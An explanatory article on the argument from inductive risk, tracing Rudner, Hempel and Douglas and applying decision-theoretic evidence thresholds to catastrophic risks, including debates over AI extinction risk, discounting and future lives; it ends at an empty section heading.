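# Inductive risk and value judgments in the assessment of catastrophic risks

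## The argument that scientists must weigh the cost of error

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Nearly all evidence is incomplete, so anyone who draws a conclusion from it must decide at some point that it is good enough. Since the mid-twentieth century, a number of philosophers have argued that whether evidence is good enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that this is a moral question. If they are right, scientists make moral judgments as part of doing science, including when they tell a government whether something is dangerous. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

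The stakes are highest in the study of catastrophes. A catastrophic risk, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic, threatens harm on a very large scale. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Both definitions are disputed. People who assess such risks usually have little direct evidence, because the event has never happened, and they often cannot wait for more evidence.

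An assessor can miss a real hazard (a false negative) or report one that does not exist (a false positive). Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, gives the example of a scientist who must judge whether a stretch of coast will collapse into the sea within five years. A false positive may uproot residents for nothing and disrupt tourism, while a false negative may leave people injured and their property destroyed. Statisticians apply the two labels to whatever hypothesis they are testing, so wrongly accepting "this drug is safe" would count as a false positive. In risk assessment it is clearer to apply them to the hazard, so that wrongly believing the drug safe is a false negative however the hypothesis is worded.

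With a given test, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other. Institutions routinely make this trade in different ways. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that an emergency room sends many healthy people for heart tests to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to convect as few innocent ones as possible. Nobody thinks the hospital or the court has made a mistake about evidence, because they are guarding against different harms.

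### The division of labour and the value-free ideal

On a common view of expert advice, experts establish how likely a harm is, and citizens, mostly through the governments they elect, decide how much it matters and what to do about it. This view is attractive because a toxicologist knows more than other people about toxins but no more than they do about how to weigh lives against money. It also lets citizens who disagree about politics use the same figures, provided nobody's politics influenced them.

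This picture rests on the value-free ideal, the view that moral, social and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. Despite its name, the ideal allows epistemic values, which serve the search for truth and which its defenders distinguish from these non-epistemic ones. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, lists predictive accuracy, explanatory power and consistency as epistemic values, and philosophers now widely accept that such values belong everywhere in scientific reasoning. Most also accept a role for non-epistemic values when scientists choose what to study, respect limits on experiments with human subjects, and decide what to do with a finding. The ideal excludes non-epistemic values from the choice of method (ethical limits aside), the recording of data and the interpretation of results.

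In his 1982 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, Ernan McMullin held that a scientist's work as a scientist does not include judging the practical consequences of error. On this view, whoever applies a result must consider the damage it would do if it were false. The argument from inductive risk challenges the claim that scientists can leave this judgment to others.

### Rudner's argument

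The best-known version of this argument comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner began by setting aside the arguments that people on his own side usually offered: that having a science at all reflects a value judgment, that choosing a problem reflects another, and that scientists have biases. Defenders of value-freedom replied that the decision to do science comes before science, that choosing a problem is not part of solving it, and that bias is a fault to reduce. Rudner wanted to show that the scientific method itself requires a value judgment, one that even a perfect scientist could not avoid.

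1. A scientist, as a scientist, accepts and rejects hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, or the probability high enough, to warrant accepting it.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, in the ordinary ethical sense, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore a scientist, as a scientist, makes value judgments.

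He illustrated the fourth step with two cases from industrial quality control. One hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and the other is that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. We would demand much more confidence about the drug, because a mistake there could kill people, while a mistake about the buckles would be a nuisance. Even if the evidence were equally good in both cases, it would be reasonable to ship the buckles and hold back the drug.

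The argument also applies to statistical testing, where a researcher must choose a significance level. This level fixes how often the test will report an effect when there is none, which is about one time in twenty at the 5 per cent level. According to a statistics textbook that Rudner quoted, the usual levels of 5 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.3 per cent had become established in practice without any rigid theoretical justification. The data cannot determine the level, so someone must decide how much risk of error is tolerable. Rudner held that this decision depends on the consequences of the error.

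Opponents have attacked the first step most, suggesting that scientists need not accept any hypothesis and can simply report how probable it is. Rudner anticipated this objection and replied that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again raises the question of how much evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, still held that scientists should assign probabilities and leave acceptance alone, and Isaac Levi distinguished accepting a claim as true from acting on it.

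Belt buckles are a homely example, and one might suppose that later writers stretched the argument to cover the end of the world. In fact Rudner did it himself, on the same page. It would be instructive to know, he wrote, how high a probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had demanded for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would spread from the first explosion. He asked the same about the first time they took the Chicago pile, the earliest nuclear reactor, above its critical level. He also wanted to know why they had thought that probability high enough, if they had settled on one, and whether anybody had put the problem to themselves in this form at all. (Project physicists did calculate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.)

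The bomb fits the argument's form exactly, but it does not fit well with the quality-control model from which Rudner drew his other examples. He explained the 5 per cent level as a rate of mistakes over the long run, which has a definite meaning for a manufacturer that tests and ships thousands of lots. A catastrophic failure of the bomb experiment would leave no long run over which to count mistakes, and it could not be reversed the way a faulty product can be recalled. So the case where an error would do the most harm is also one where the usual statistical conventions give the least help in deciding how sure to be.

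Rudner did not mean to discredit science. He made no claim about how often working scientists notice that they are making value judgments, which he thought was a question for psychology and sociology. But he did think that scientists who make such judgments unconsciously leave part of their method out of control, and that objectivity requires them to be precise about which judgments they are making and which they ought to make. His argument does not include a way to weigh deaths against money. Hicks, in a review of the collection *Exploring Inductive Risk*, similarly observes that the general argument by itself offers little guidance on the relative importance of, for instance, human health and economic activity.

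### Churchman, Hempel and the name

Rudner gave credit to earlier writers, among them C. West Churchman, Russell Ackoff and the statistician Abraham Wald. Brown (2024), in *Four Traditions in the History of Values in Science (1867-2000)*, traces the idea back to William James, who in 1896 distinguished the rule of believing truth from the rule of shunning error and noted that people who favour different rules will end up with different beliefs. Churchman and Rudner both studied under Edgar Singer, a philosopher in James's pragmatist tradition at the University of Pennsylvania. Churchman published his version in 1948, five years before Rudner. It is denser and more sweeping, since he held that no fact or law of science can be settled without presupposing ethical principles, and he treated every hypothesis as a possible course of action towards some end. The rest of his argument is easy to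 accept if the reader grants this, but Rudner's version assumes less, which may be why philosophers cite it more.

Carl Hempel gave inductive risk its name. His essay "Science and Human Values" (1965) distinguishes four possible results of applying a rule for accepting hypotheses: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one, and rejecting a true one. Inductive risk is the risk of the last two. Hempel argued that nobody can say whether such a rule is good without first assigning a value or disvalue to each result. Those values will be partly moral when practical action depends on the hypothesis. When no action does, he thought the aims of science itself, such as reliable and systematic knowledge, could supply them.

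Hempel also insisted that value judgments have no logical bearing on whether a hypothesis is true, and later writers have largely kept to this limit. Values matter only in judging whether the support for the hypothesis is sufficient.

### Douglas's revival

Philosophers then mostly neglected the subject for a generation, until Douglas (2000) revived it in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* with a broader claim than Hempel's. Hempel had considered only the point at which a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists also run inductive risks at every earlier stage, whenever they choose a method, classify an observation or adopt a background assumption, because each of those choices may be mistaken and the mistake may hurt somebody.

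Her main evidence comes from research on dioxins, a family of toxic industrial pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given dioxin at three dose levels, and regulators came to rely heavily on it. Specialists later re-examined the same microscope slides of female rats' livers, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. At the middle dose, Kociba's team had counted tumours in 20 of 50 rats. The specialists in 1980 counted 27, and those in 1990 counted 9. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify many of the abnormalities, even with new categories meant to make the task clearer, and settled the matter by majority vote.

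If a pathologist calls every borderline slide harmless, she will produce false negatives, dioxin will look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. If she calls every borderline slide cancerous, industry may pay for controls that protect nobody. Hiding from her which rats received which dose, which Douglas does not oppose, doesn't solve the problem here, because the two higher doses of dioxin also poisoned the liver in ways visible under the microscope, and most of the borderline cases were at those doses.

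The case has limits as evidence. All three readings found a statistically significant excess of tumours at the two higher doses, so the dispute was mainly about how dangerous dioxin was rather than whether it was dangerous to rats. The spread also does not prove that anyone's values influenced the counts, since the categories had changed by 1990. It does show that competent people had room for judgment and that their judgments had consequences. Maine relaxed its water standards after the last reading. The choice of model mattered even more. Countries that assumed a safe dose of dioxin, below which it causes no cancer, set permissible levels about a hundred times higher than countries such as the United States that assumed some risk at any dose. The rat data could not rule out either assumption, because a study with 50 animals at each dose cannot detect a one per cent increase in cancer.

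Douglas added a moral argument in her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. As Fagan summarises it in a review, everyone has a general responsibility to consider the consequences of being wrong, and there is no good reason to exempt scientists. We blame reckless drivers, for example, even when they meant no harm. Scientists could be exempt if the search for truth outweighed every other good, but societies evidently do not believe that it does, since they forbid some experiments on people and cancel some expensive machines. Fagan finds the argument plausible but thinks it needs more support from ethical theory.

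Douglas exempted some scientific decisions from her claim that values matter. Errors in research on the coherence of atom beams, for example, would harm nobody. Other errors have consequences that nobody could foresee. And where there is virtually no chance of error, she thought there was little point in dwelling on the consequences, just as nobody plans the day around meteorites. That last exemption works for ordinary harms but is much less safe for catastrophes, which can be so harmful that even a one-in-a-million chance deserves attention.

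### Why the argument does not license wishful thinking

Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in science, in response to the worry that if moral values may affect what scientists accept, they may believe whatever suits their politics. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when scientists rightly refuse to experiment on people without their consent. In an indirect role, a value only helps to set how much evidence is enough. Douglas allows indirect roles throughout research. She allows direct roles when scientists choose topics and methods or decide how to use results, but not when they characterise data, interpret evidence or accept theories.

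Moving families out of their homes near a coastal cliff for nothing would be bad, so a scientist may reasonably want stronger evidence before announcing that the cliff will fall. But as Lewens argues, how bad it would be to move them needlessly has no bearing on how likely a collapse is. Likewise, the horror of human extinction is no evidence that extinction is coming, nor are the benefits of a new technology evidence that it is safe. Two assessors might agree that the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand and still disagree about whether anyone should call the technology safe, because they weigh the errors differently.

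Critics have found the distinction harder to draw than it looks. Elliott identifies several versions of it in Douglas's writings. One separates values that give reasons from values that set standards of evidence, and another separates the results a scientist intends from the results of being wrong. He also asks why a scientist who must consider the consequences of being wrong should ignore the consequences of being right, since anyone who judges actions purely by their consequences would count both. He doubts that the distinction can do much to regulate research, because scientists often cannot tell by introspection whether a value raised their standard of evidence or made the evidence look better. Lewens argues that values may bear directly on a claim whose key terms are partly evaluative. These are fair objections to the distinction as a working rule, but Hempel's logical point still holds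 for ordinary factual claims, and that is enough to answer the charge of wishful thinking.

The value-free ideal still has defenders, though Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among philosophers who work on the subject that it is untenable. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) defend the ideal in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They argue that the fallibility of science does not by itself make its evidential standards arbitrary, and that a significance test only admits a piece of evidence, whereas scientists accept a theory after many different checks. They also argue that social values would make disputes harder to settle, since people have no shared way of justifying them. This is a serious defence of science as a long collective enterprise that can wait for more evidence. It is less helpful to a panel that must advise a government by the end of the month,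 and Uygun Tunç and Tunç treat policy advice as the setting where a more modest version of the argument from inductive risk is most plausible.

### Where values can enter a risk assessment

A safety panel might write that the chance of an experiment causing a global catastrophe is below one in a million, which is low enough to proceed. "Low enough" expresses an evidential threshold, which is the strength of evidence or the probability at which one accepts a claim or takes an action. Rudner's argument applies directly to this threshold.

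Setting a threshold requires some account of how bad each error would be. Decision theorists provide this with a loss function, a rule that assigns a loss to each combination of action and outcome, much as Hempel wanted a value for each of his four results. Someone has to choose those losses. It may be fairly easy to estimate the loss from cancelling a harmless experiment, but the loss from killing everyone is harder to estimate and depends, among other things, on whether to count people who would then never be born.

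The word "catastrophe" also needs a definition. A panel that counts only human extinction will report a lower risk than a panel that also counts a disaster with a hundred million dead, even if the two agree on every physical fact.

Douglas's rat liver example gives reason to doubt that even the estimate itself, the one in a million, belongs wholly to the experts. Anyone who wants to keep the old division of labour will try to defend it at this step. But before regulators had a cancer risk to compare with any threshold, pathologists had decided how to classify the borderline slides, and toxicologists had chosen a model for the doses that nobody could test.

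## How the cost of error sets the standard of evidence

Rudner held that we should demand stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious, but he gave no rule for how much stronger. Decision theory has a simple rule for any choice about whether to go ahead with something that might be dangerous.

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real. Going ahead brings a benefit *B* if the hazard is absent and a net loss *L* if it is real, while leaving the thing alone brings neither. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For going ahead, that is (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*, and going ahead is the better option when this comes to more than zero:

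1. (1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*
2. *B* > *p* × (*B* + *L*)
3. *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side of the last line is the evidential threshold. If *B* and *L* are equal, the threshold is one half, so "more likely than not" is the right standard only when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If *L* is far larger than *B*, the threshold is close to *B*/*L*, so a loss ten times worse makes the tolerable probability about ten times smaller.

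Suppose a traveller can take an early train to the airport or a later one. The later train gives her an extra hour at home, but if it is badly delayed she will miss her flight and lose 19 hours waiting for the next. She should take the later train only if the chance of a bad delay is below 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. If she is flying to her sister's wedding, and missing it would be as bad for her as losing 999 hours, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. The trains are as punctual as before, but she may need stronger evidence of their punctuality before taking the later one.

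The rule assumes that expected value is the right guide. Somebody who especially dislikes large losses would set the threshold lower. The rule also assumes that someone can put *B* and *L* on one scale, which is easy when both are measured in hours and very hard when one of them is the end of civilisation. *B* has to include any harm the activity would prevent, such as the deaths that would follow from withholding a life-saving vaccine.

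### How much data a small probability needs

When the data are fixed, reducing false negatives means accepting more false positives, but collecting more data can reduce both. A laboratory might test batches of flour for a toxin, with readings that average 10 for safe batches and 30 for contaminated ones. Single readings vary around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the laboratory rejects every batch that reads above 20, it will reject about 16 per cent of the safe batches and pass about 16 per cent of the contaminated ones. Lowering the cut-off to 10 reduces the share of contaminated batches that pass to about 2 per cent, but half of the safe batches are then rejected. If the laboratory instead keeps the cut-off at 20 and averages four independent readings of each batch, the standard deviation halves and both error rates fall to about 2 per cent.

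Showing that a disaster is very unlikely takes an enormous amount of data. Suppose people have done something *n* times without an accident, and each time was an independent trial with the same probability *p* of an accident. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would give the clean record a chance of less than 5 per cent. When *p* is small, this leaves an upper bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without an accident therefore support the claim that the risk per trial is below about 3 per cent. Supporting the claim that it is below one in a million takes about three million accident-free trials, or about 4.6 million for 99 per cent confidence instead of 95.

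The American space shuttle shows how little a short safety record can prove. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Those 24 flights showed only that the risk per flight was probably below about 12 per cent. The philosopher Huw Price recalls in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that NASA's managers told the official inquiry they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. The flight record was compatible with both figures. To support their figure from the record alone, the managers would have needed 300,000 clean flights, or one a day for more than 800 years.

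By Price's rough count, airlines run about 100,000 flights a day, so in ten months they complete the 30 million flights that could support an upper bound of one in ten million on the risk per flight. There is no long run of identical trials for an event that happens once, such as the first test of an atomic bomb, or for a technology that changes with each new version. Johnson (2022), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, adds that regulators in other fields can work to reduce uncertainty, whereas the purpose of an experiment is to go beyond existing knowledge. A claim that such an experiment has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe therefore has to rest on theory and indirect evidence.

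### No evidence of harm, and the burden of proof

"There is no evidence of harm" can mean that researchers looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody looked carefully. Finding nothing is good evidence that there is no harm only if the search would probably have found any harm that existed.

Suppose a regulator thinks a chemical has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and orders a study that would catch the danger only one time in five. The study finds nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then lowers the chance of danger to about 8 per cent. If the study could catch the danger 99 times in 100, the same result would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. (Both figures assume that the study never raises a false alarm.) In either case the researchers could truthfully report no evidence of harm. Studies that use groups of 50 rats, like the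 dioxin study, can miss substantial risks. By the rule of three, even if no rat in a group developed a tumour, the risk could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

The evidence often does not show clearly whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and competent assessors give estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, the formula cannot be used to decide until someone picks a number. Institutions usually settle such cases with a burden of proof, a rule that says which side must produce the evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the activity goes ahead when the burden is on the people who fear the hazard, and waits when it is on the people who want to proceed. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must normally show that it is safe enough, whereas a defendant does not have to show that he is innocent. Price concludes that when one error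 is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be lopsided too.

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to shift the burden in this way. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh roughly defines it as the rule that a decision-maker should not choose policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on AI and international law, distinguishes a strong version, which requires governments to regulate, from a weak version, which only justifies them if they do. Under the weak version, unsettled science is no longer a sufficient argument against regulation, but a government may still choose to do nothing.

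### "Big bang, low bar"

Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks even well-qualified people get this wrong in public, and he suggests the slogan "big bang, low bar" as a reminder as handy as "correlation is not causation". The principle follows from the formula when *B* is held fixed, since the threshold falls as *L* rises.

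His main example of the mistake is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argues that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations to build AI, which benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening calls for regulation. It also argues that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

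Price replies that leading AI researchers have raised the concern, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and that wrongly dismissing it could kill eight billion people. He argues that anyone who dismisses it therefore needs to be extremely sure, and that *Nature* cannot have had the expertise to be that sure. He says he is not taking a side on whether the risk is real. He compares the editorial to the response to engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals for the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the eve of the launch, they warned that the weather was too cold, but NASA officials objected angrily and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Price admits the comparison is imperfect, because those engineers had designed the system they were worried about and NASA had procedures for hearing them. But AI had no such institutions, so he thinks the responsibility fell on influential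 voices, including *Nature*.

Price is not a neutral observer. He is a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, according to the preprint of *Big Bang, Low Bar*. In *Nature and the machines*, he and Matthew Connolly had already accused *Nature* of failing to consider the cost of error, and in October 2023 the journal published a letter from them arguing that AI governance must also deal with long-term risks.

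The charge is only half right. If talk of extinction does strengthen the companies and weaken regulation, those are costs of a false alarm, and the editorial did consider them. On Price's account, it did not give comparable attention to the cost of a false negative. An editor could reasonably argue that AI's present harms deserve more attention than they get. But calling concern about extinction fearmongering also implies that the risk is too small to matter, and that claim needs a great deal of evidence.

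Price is less convincing when he says how low the threshold should be. He assumes about three serious airline accidents a year, or roughly one in ten million flights, and offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But the threshold depends on *B* as well as *L*. The aviation figure reflects the risk people accept for the benefits of a flight when the worst outcome is the death of everyone on board. Advanced AI could do far more harm than a plane crash and far more good than a flight, and the comparison doesn't establish the ratio of that harm to that good.

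### The cost of false alarms

A low standard of evidence produces more false alarms, which also do harm. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, warns in a review of the public understanding of risk against "probability neglect", in which a strong emotional reaction leads people to spend too much on avoiding a very unlikely outcome. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on a BMJ blog, raised a similar worry about AI, arguing that misinformation, biased algorithms and losses of privacy seem trivial next to human annihilation, although they are happening now.

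Whether talk about extinction crowds out these problems is an empirical question, and Swoboda and colleagues found the claim largely unsupported. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk, and interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. This evidence is thin, since it consists mostly of search trends, continued funding for ethics organisations and a few political decisions. One of the writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a pause in AI development. They concede that there may be some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk, but critics have not shown that the distraction is large.

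The cost of a false alarm also depends heavily on how people respond to it. Take a project that would bring a benefit of 1,000 units if it is safe and a loss of a million if it is not. By the formula, halting it makes sense only if the probability of the hazard is above about 1 in 1,000. Suppose an investigation would cost 1 unit and have an even chance of finding the hazard, if there is one, in time to stop the project. The investigation is worthwhile if *p* × ½ × 1,000,000 is greater than 1, or *p* is above 2 in a million. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, then, investigating the project is justified but halting it is not. If the investigation also had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly condemning a safe project, that would add an expected cost of about 10 units and raise the threshold for investigating to about 22 in a million, which is eleven times higher but still far below the threshold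 for halting.

People on both sides of the AI debate have failed to distinguish the probability of catastrophe that would justify research from the higher probability that would justify a shutdown. In 2023 many researchers and executives signed a statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres at once, and the researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. This does not follow if a signatory thinks the probability is high enough to justify research but too low to justify a shutdown. The objection is fairer to anyone who puts the chance of imminent extinction at several per cent, because with a loss that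 large, a low probability is enough to justify a shutdown too.

Price makes a similar slip when he treats the level of risk that would be "acceptable" as the bar for "taking the risk seriously". A limit of one in ten million on acceptable risk would be a reason to stop building advanced AI unless someone could show that the risk was within that limit. His complaint about *Nature* requires only that the risk be high enough to be worth discussing and studying.

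In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that we should allow at least a 1 per cent chance that artificial superintelligence will arrive within five years, and that we cannot be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, without specifying what form these should take. One commenter replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, that AI companies and some governments already take the risk seriously, and that a blanket ban on AI research would be harmful. The harm of a ban is not a reason against investigation. But "precautionary measures" could mean anything from a safety test to a moratorium, and each would have to meet its own standard of evidence.

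### Who has to argue for the probability

Even if the probability threshold is low, someone has to show that the risk reaches it. David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, complains that people often skip this step. He is criticising longtermists, who think that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. One of them, Chappell, had written that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad thinks it is too easy to defend an implausible claim by saying that it must deserve at least a modest probability and then appealing to the size of the stakes. Anyone can invent a future in which captors make everybody listen to Christmas carols endlessly, and nobody should give it a probability of 1 per cent. There are countless such stories, and most of them exclude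 one another, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad thinks that anyone who assigns a higher probability to a strong and implausible claim has to argue for that probability.

Chappell replied in the comments that the carol story is far less credible than the claims he had in mind, and that he had been explaining how expected value works, not defending a particular number. He also objected that Thorstad was treating his own sense of what is implausible as the default and leaving everyone else to argue against it.

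Thorstad is right that a low threshold is not evidence that a risk meets it, because the size of *L* affects only how probable a hazard must be before it matters. His arithmetic is most damaging to claims with many parts, such as his main target, the claim that the risk of extinction is high now, will fall enormously within a few centuries and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. It has less force against the simpler claim that a particular technology might kill everyone. Chappell is also right that a burden of proof needs a justification. If the justification is the harm an error would do, the burden will not always fall on the person who raises the alarm.

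Price considers a related objection, that his principle would prohibit almost anything if somebody claimed a big enough disaster. He answers that we should rely on experts, and says the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. He cites a 2021 survey of people who work on AI risk, many of whom presumably chose the field because they were already worried. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* proposes a stricter test. Before acting on an alarming expected loss, people should be confident that the probability is at least some stated figure and that the harm is no more than some stated size, and they should check whether rival hypotheses would produce equally alarming numbers. The carol story fails this test because nobody can justify any minimum probability for it.

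### One step or the whole series

People who agree on a threshold may still disagree about what to apply it to. Vredenburgh points out that each decision to build or release a slightly more advanced AI system may add very little risk, while the whole series adds a great deal. If a thousand systems each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the total is about 1 per cent. A rule that forbids any risk above 1 in 1,000 would permit each system if they were assessed separately, but would forbid the series as a whole. The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to assess each step or the whole series, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider one step at a time.

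The problem is worse for a fixed limit on probability than for the formula at the start of this section. If each step brings its own benefit, the benefits and risks grow roughly together over the series, so the formula gives about the same answer whether the steps are judged one by one or together. A government loses this protection if it won't put figures on *B* and *L* and uses a simple cap on risk instead.

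In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree with Vredenburgh about the politics but not about the principle. They argue that a decision-maker should take into account that each step makes later steps harder to avoid, since societies come to depend on the systems they adopt. And if the risk keeps growing, it must eventually exceed any limit, even if nobody can tell exactly when. This shows that an ideal regulator would stop somewhere. But Vredenburgh had already observed that the limit is likely to be vague, and an official ruling on the next system can always say that one more will make no difference.

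## What goes into the loss function for a catastrophe

The threshold *B*/(*B* + *L*) depends on the benefit of going ahead, *B*, and the loss if the hazard is real, *L*. To estimate these for a possible global catastrophe, people must first decide which losses count, and thoughtful people give answers that differ by a factor of more than a million.

### Present deaths and future lives

The simplest way to measure the loss from a catastrophe is to count deaths, and a disaster that killed everyone now alive would cause about 8 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this left out most of what would be lost. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger,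 because survivors could rebuild and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If only deaths count, that difference is small, because at today's population killing the last 1 per cent would add about 80 million deaths to a toll of nearly 8 billion.

Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), quotes Parfit's comparison and estimates how many future lives could be lost. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom regards this as conservative because it leaves out the settlement of space and minds that run on computers. Including them raises his estimate to at least 10⁵² lives.

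Bostrom counts these lives at full value by assuming that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it happens or whether the person exists yet. He presents this as a simplified version of one class of moral theories and does not argue that those theories are correct. On a rival view, a person who never exists loses nothing, so extinction is bad only for the people alive when it happens. More research on the hazard will not settle which view is right, and both have awkward consequences. If merely possible people count for nothing, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to conceive a child who would know only agony. Counting them fully makes it hard to explain why a couple's choice to have no children is not comparable to letting a child die.

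The table measures benefits and losses in lives and shows how much the threshold depends on what goes into each.

| Benefit of going ahead (*B*) | Loss if the hazard is real (*L*) | Threshold *B*/(*B* + *L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives | 8 billion lives, everyone now alive | about 1.25 in ten million |
| 1,000 lives | 10¹⁶ future lives | about one in ten trillion |
| 1 billion lives | 8 billion lives, everyone now alive | about 11 per cent |

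Suppose an experiment would save 1,000 lives if it is safe but might cause human extinction. Someone who counts only present people and someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives would both stop it if the chance of extinction were one in a million, and both would allow it if the chance were one in a quadrillion. They would disagree if the chance were one in a billion, because the second person's threshold for stopping the experiment is below that and the first person's is above it. Their dispute about values changes the decision only when the estimated probability lies between their thresholds, so they should check whether it does before arguing about whether the unborn matter.

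For a technology that would save a billion lives, the threshold is 11 per cent if the loss is 8 billion lives and about one in ten million if the loss is 10¹⁶ lives. Estimates of 5 per cent and one in a thousand both fall between these thresholds.

But a fair comparison would count future lives in the benefit as well as in the loss. Bostrom himself thinks that saving a billion people would almost certainly matter more through its effect on the total risk of extinction, for better or worse, than through the lives directly saved. Suppose a technology would reduce the probability of extinction from other causes by one in a million. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that reduction saves an expected 10 billion lives, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction from the technology itself is also about one in a million. The number of future lives cancels out, and the decision depends on whether the technology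 removes more risk than it adds.

### Discounting the future

The figure of 10¹⁶ also depends on a forecast. Bostrom first describes it as the number of lives there could be, then treats it as the least we should expect to lose. These are the same only if humanity, after avoiding this catastrophe, would avoid all others for a billion years. He reports that people who have examined the subject typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10 per cent in every century, avoiding one catastrophe would gain about ten more centuries on average, or some 10 billion lives at Bostrom's rate of a billion per century. The threshold in the table's first row would then fall only from 1.25 in ten million to about 0.6 in ten million. For the expected loss to approach 10¹⁶, the risk has to drop to about one in ten million per century and stay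 there, which is the kind of claim that Thorstad thinks longtermists need to argue for. Part of the apparent disagreement about the moral worth of future people is therefore about how long humanity is likely to survive.

Economists usually give distant losses less weight in a different way, by discounting them. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Bostrom's billion people, each living a century, amount to ten million new lives a year. At 1 per cent, all of those future lives, continuing forever, are together worth about a billion present lives. At 0.1 per cent, the total is 10 billion. That matches the result for a 10 per cent risk of extinction in each century, because a steady risk and a steady discount rate reduce the total in the same way.

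One reason for discounting is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them than to us. This makes sense for money but is much less persuasive for deaths. The other reason is pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. At 1 per cent a year, a child who dies in 200 years because of something buried today counts for about a seventh of a child who dies now, and many philosophers find that indefensible. Economists who favour a positive rate reply that, without one, the present generation might have to make nearly unlimited sacrifices for later generations.

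The choice has had practical effects in climate economics. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that the Stern Review, a 2007 British report that called for strong action, set pure time preference at about zero and that its conclusions depended on this. The philosopher David Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, adds that the standard discounting formula contains judgments about inequality and risk as well as time, even though it looks technical.

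### The value of what is given up

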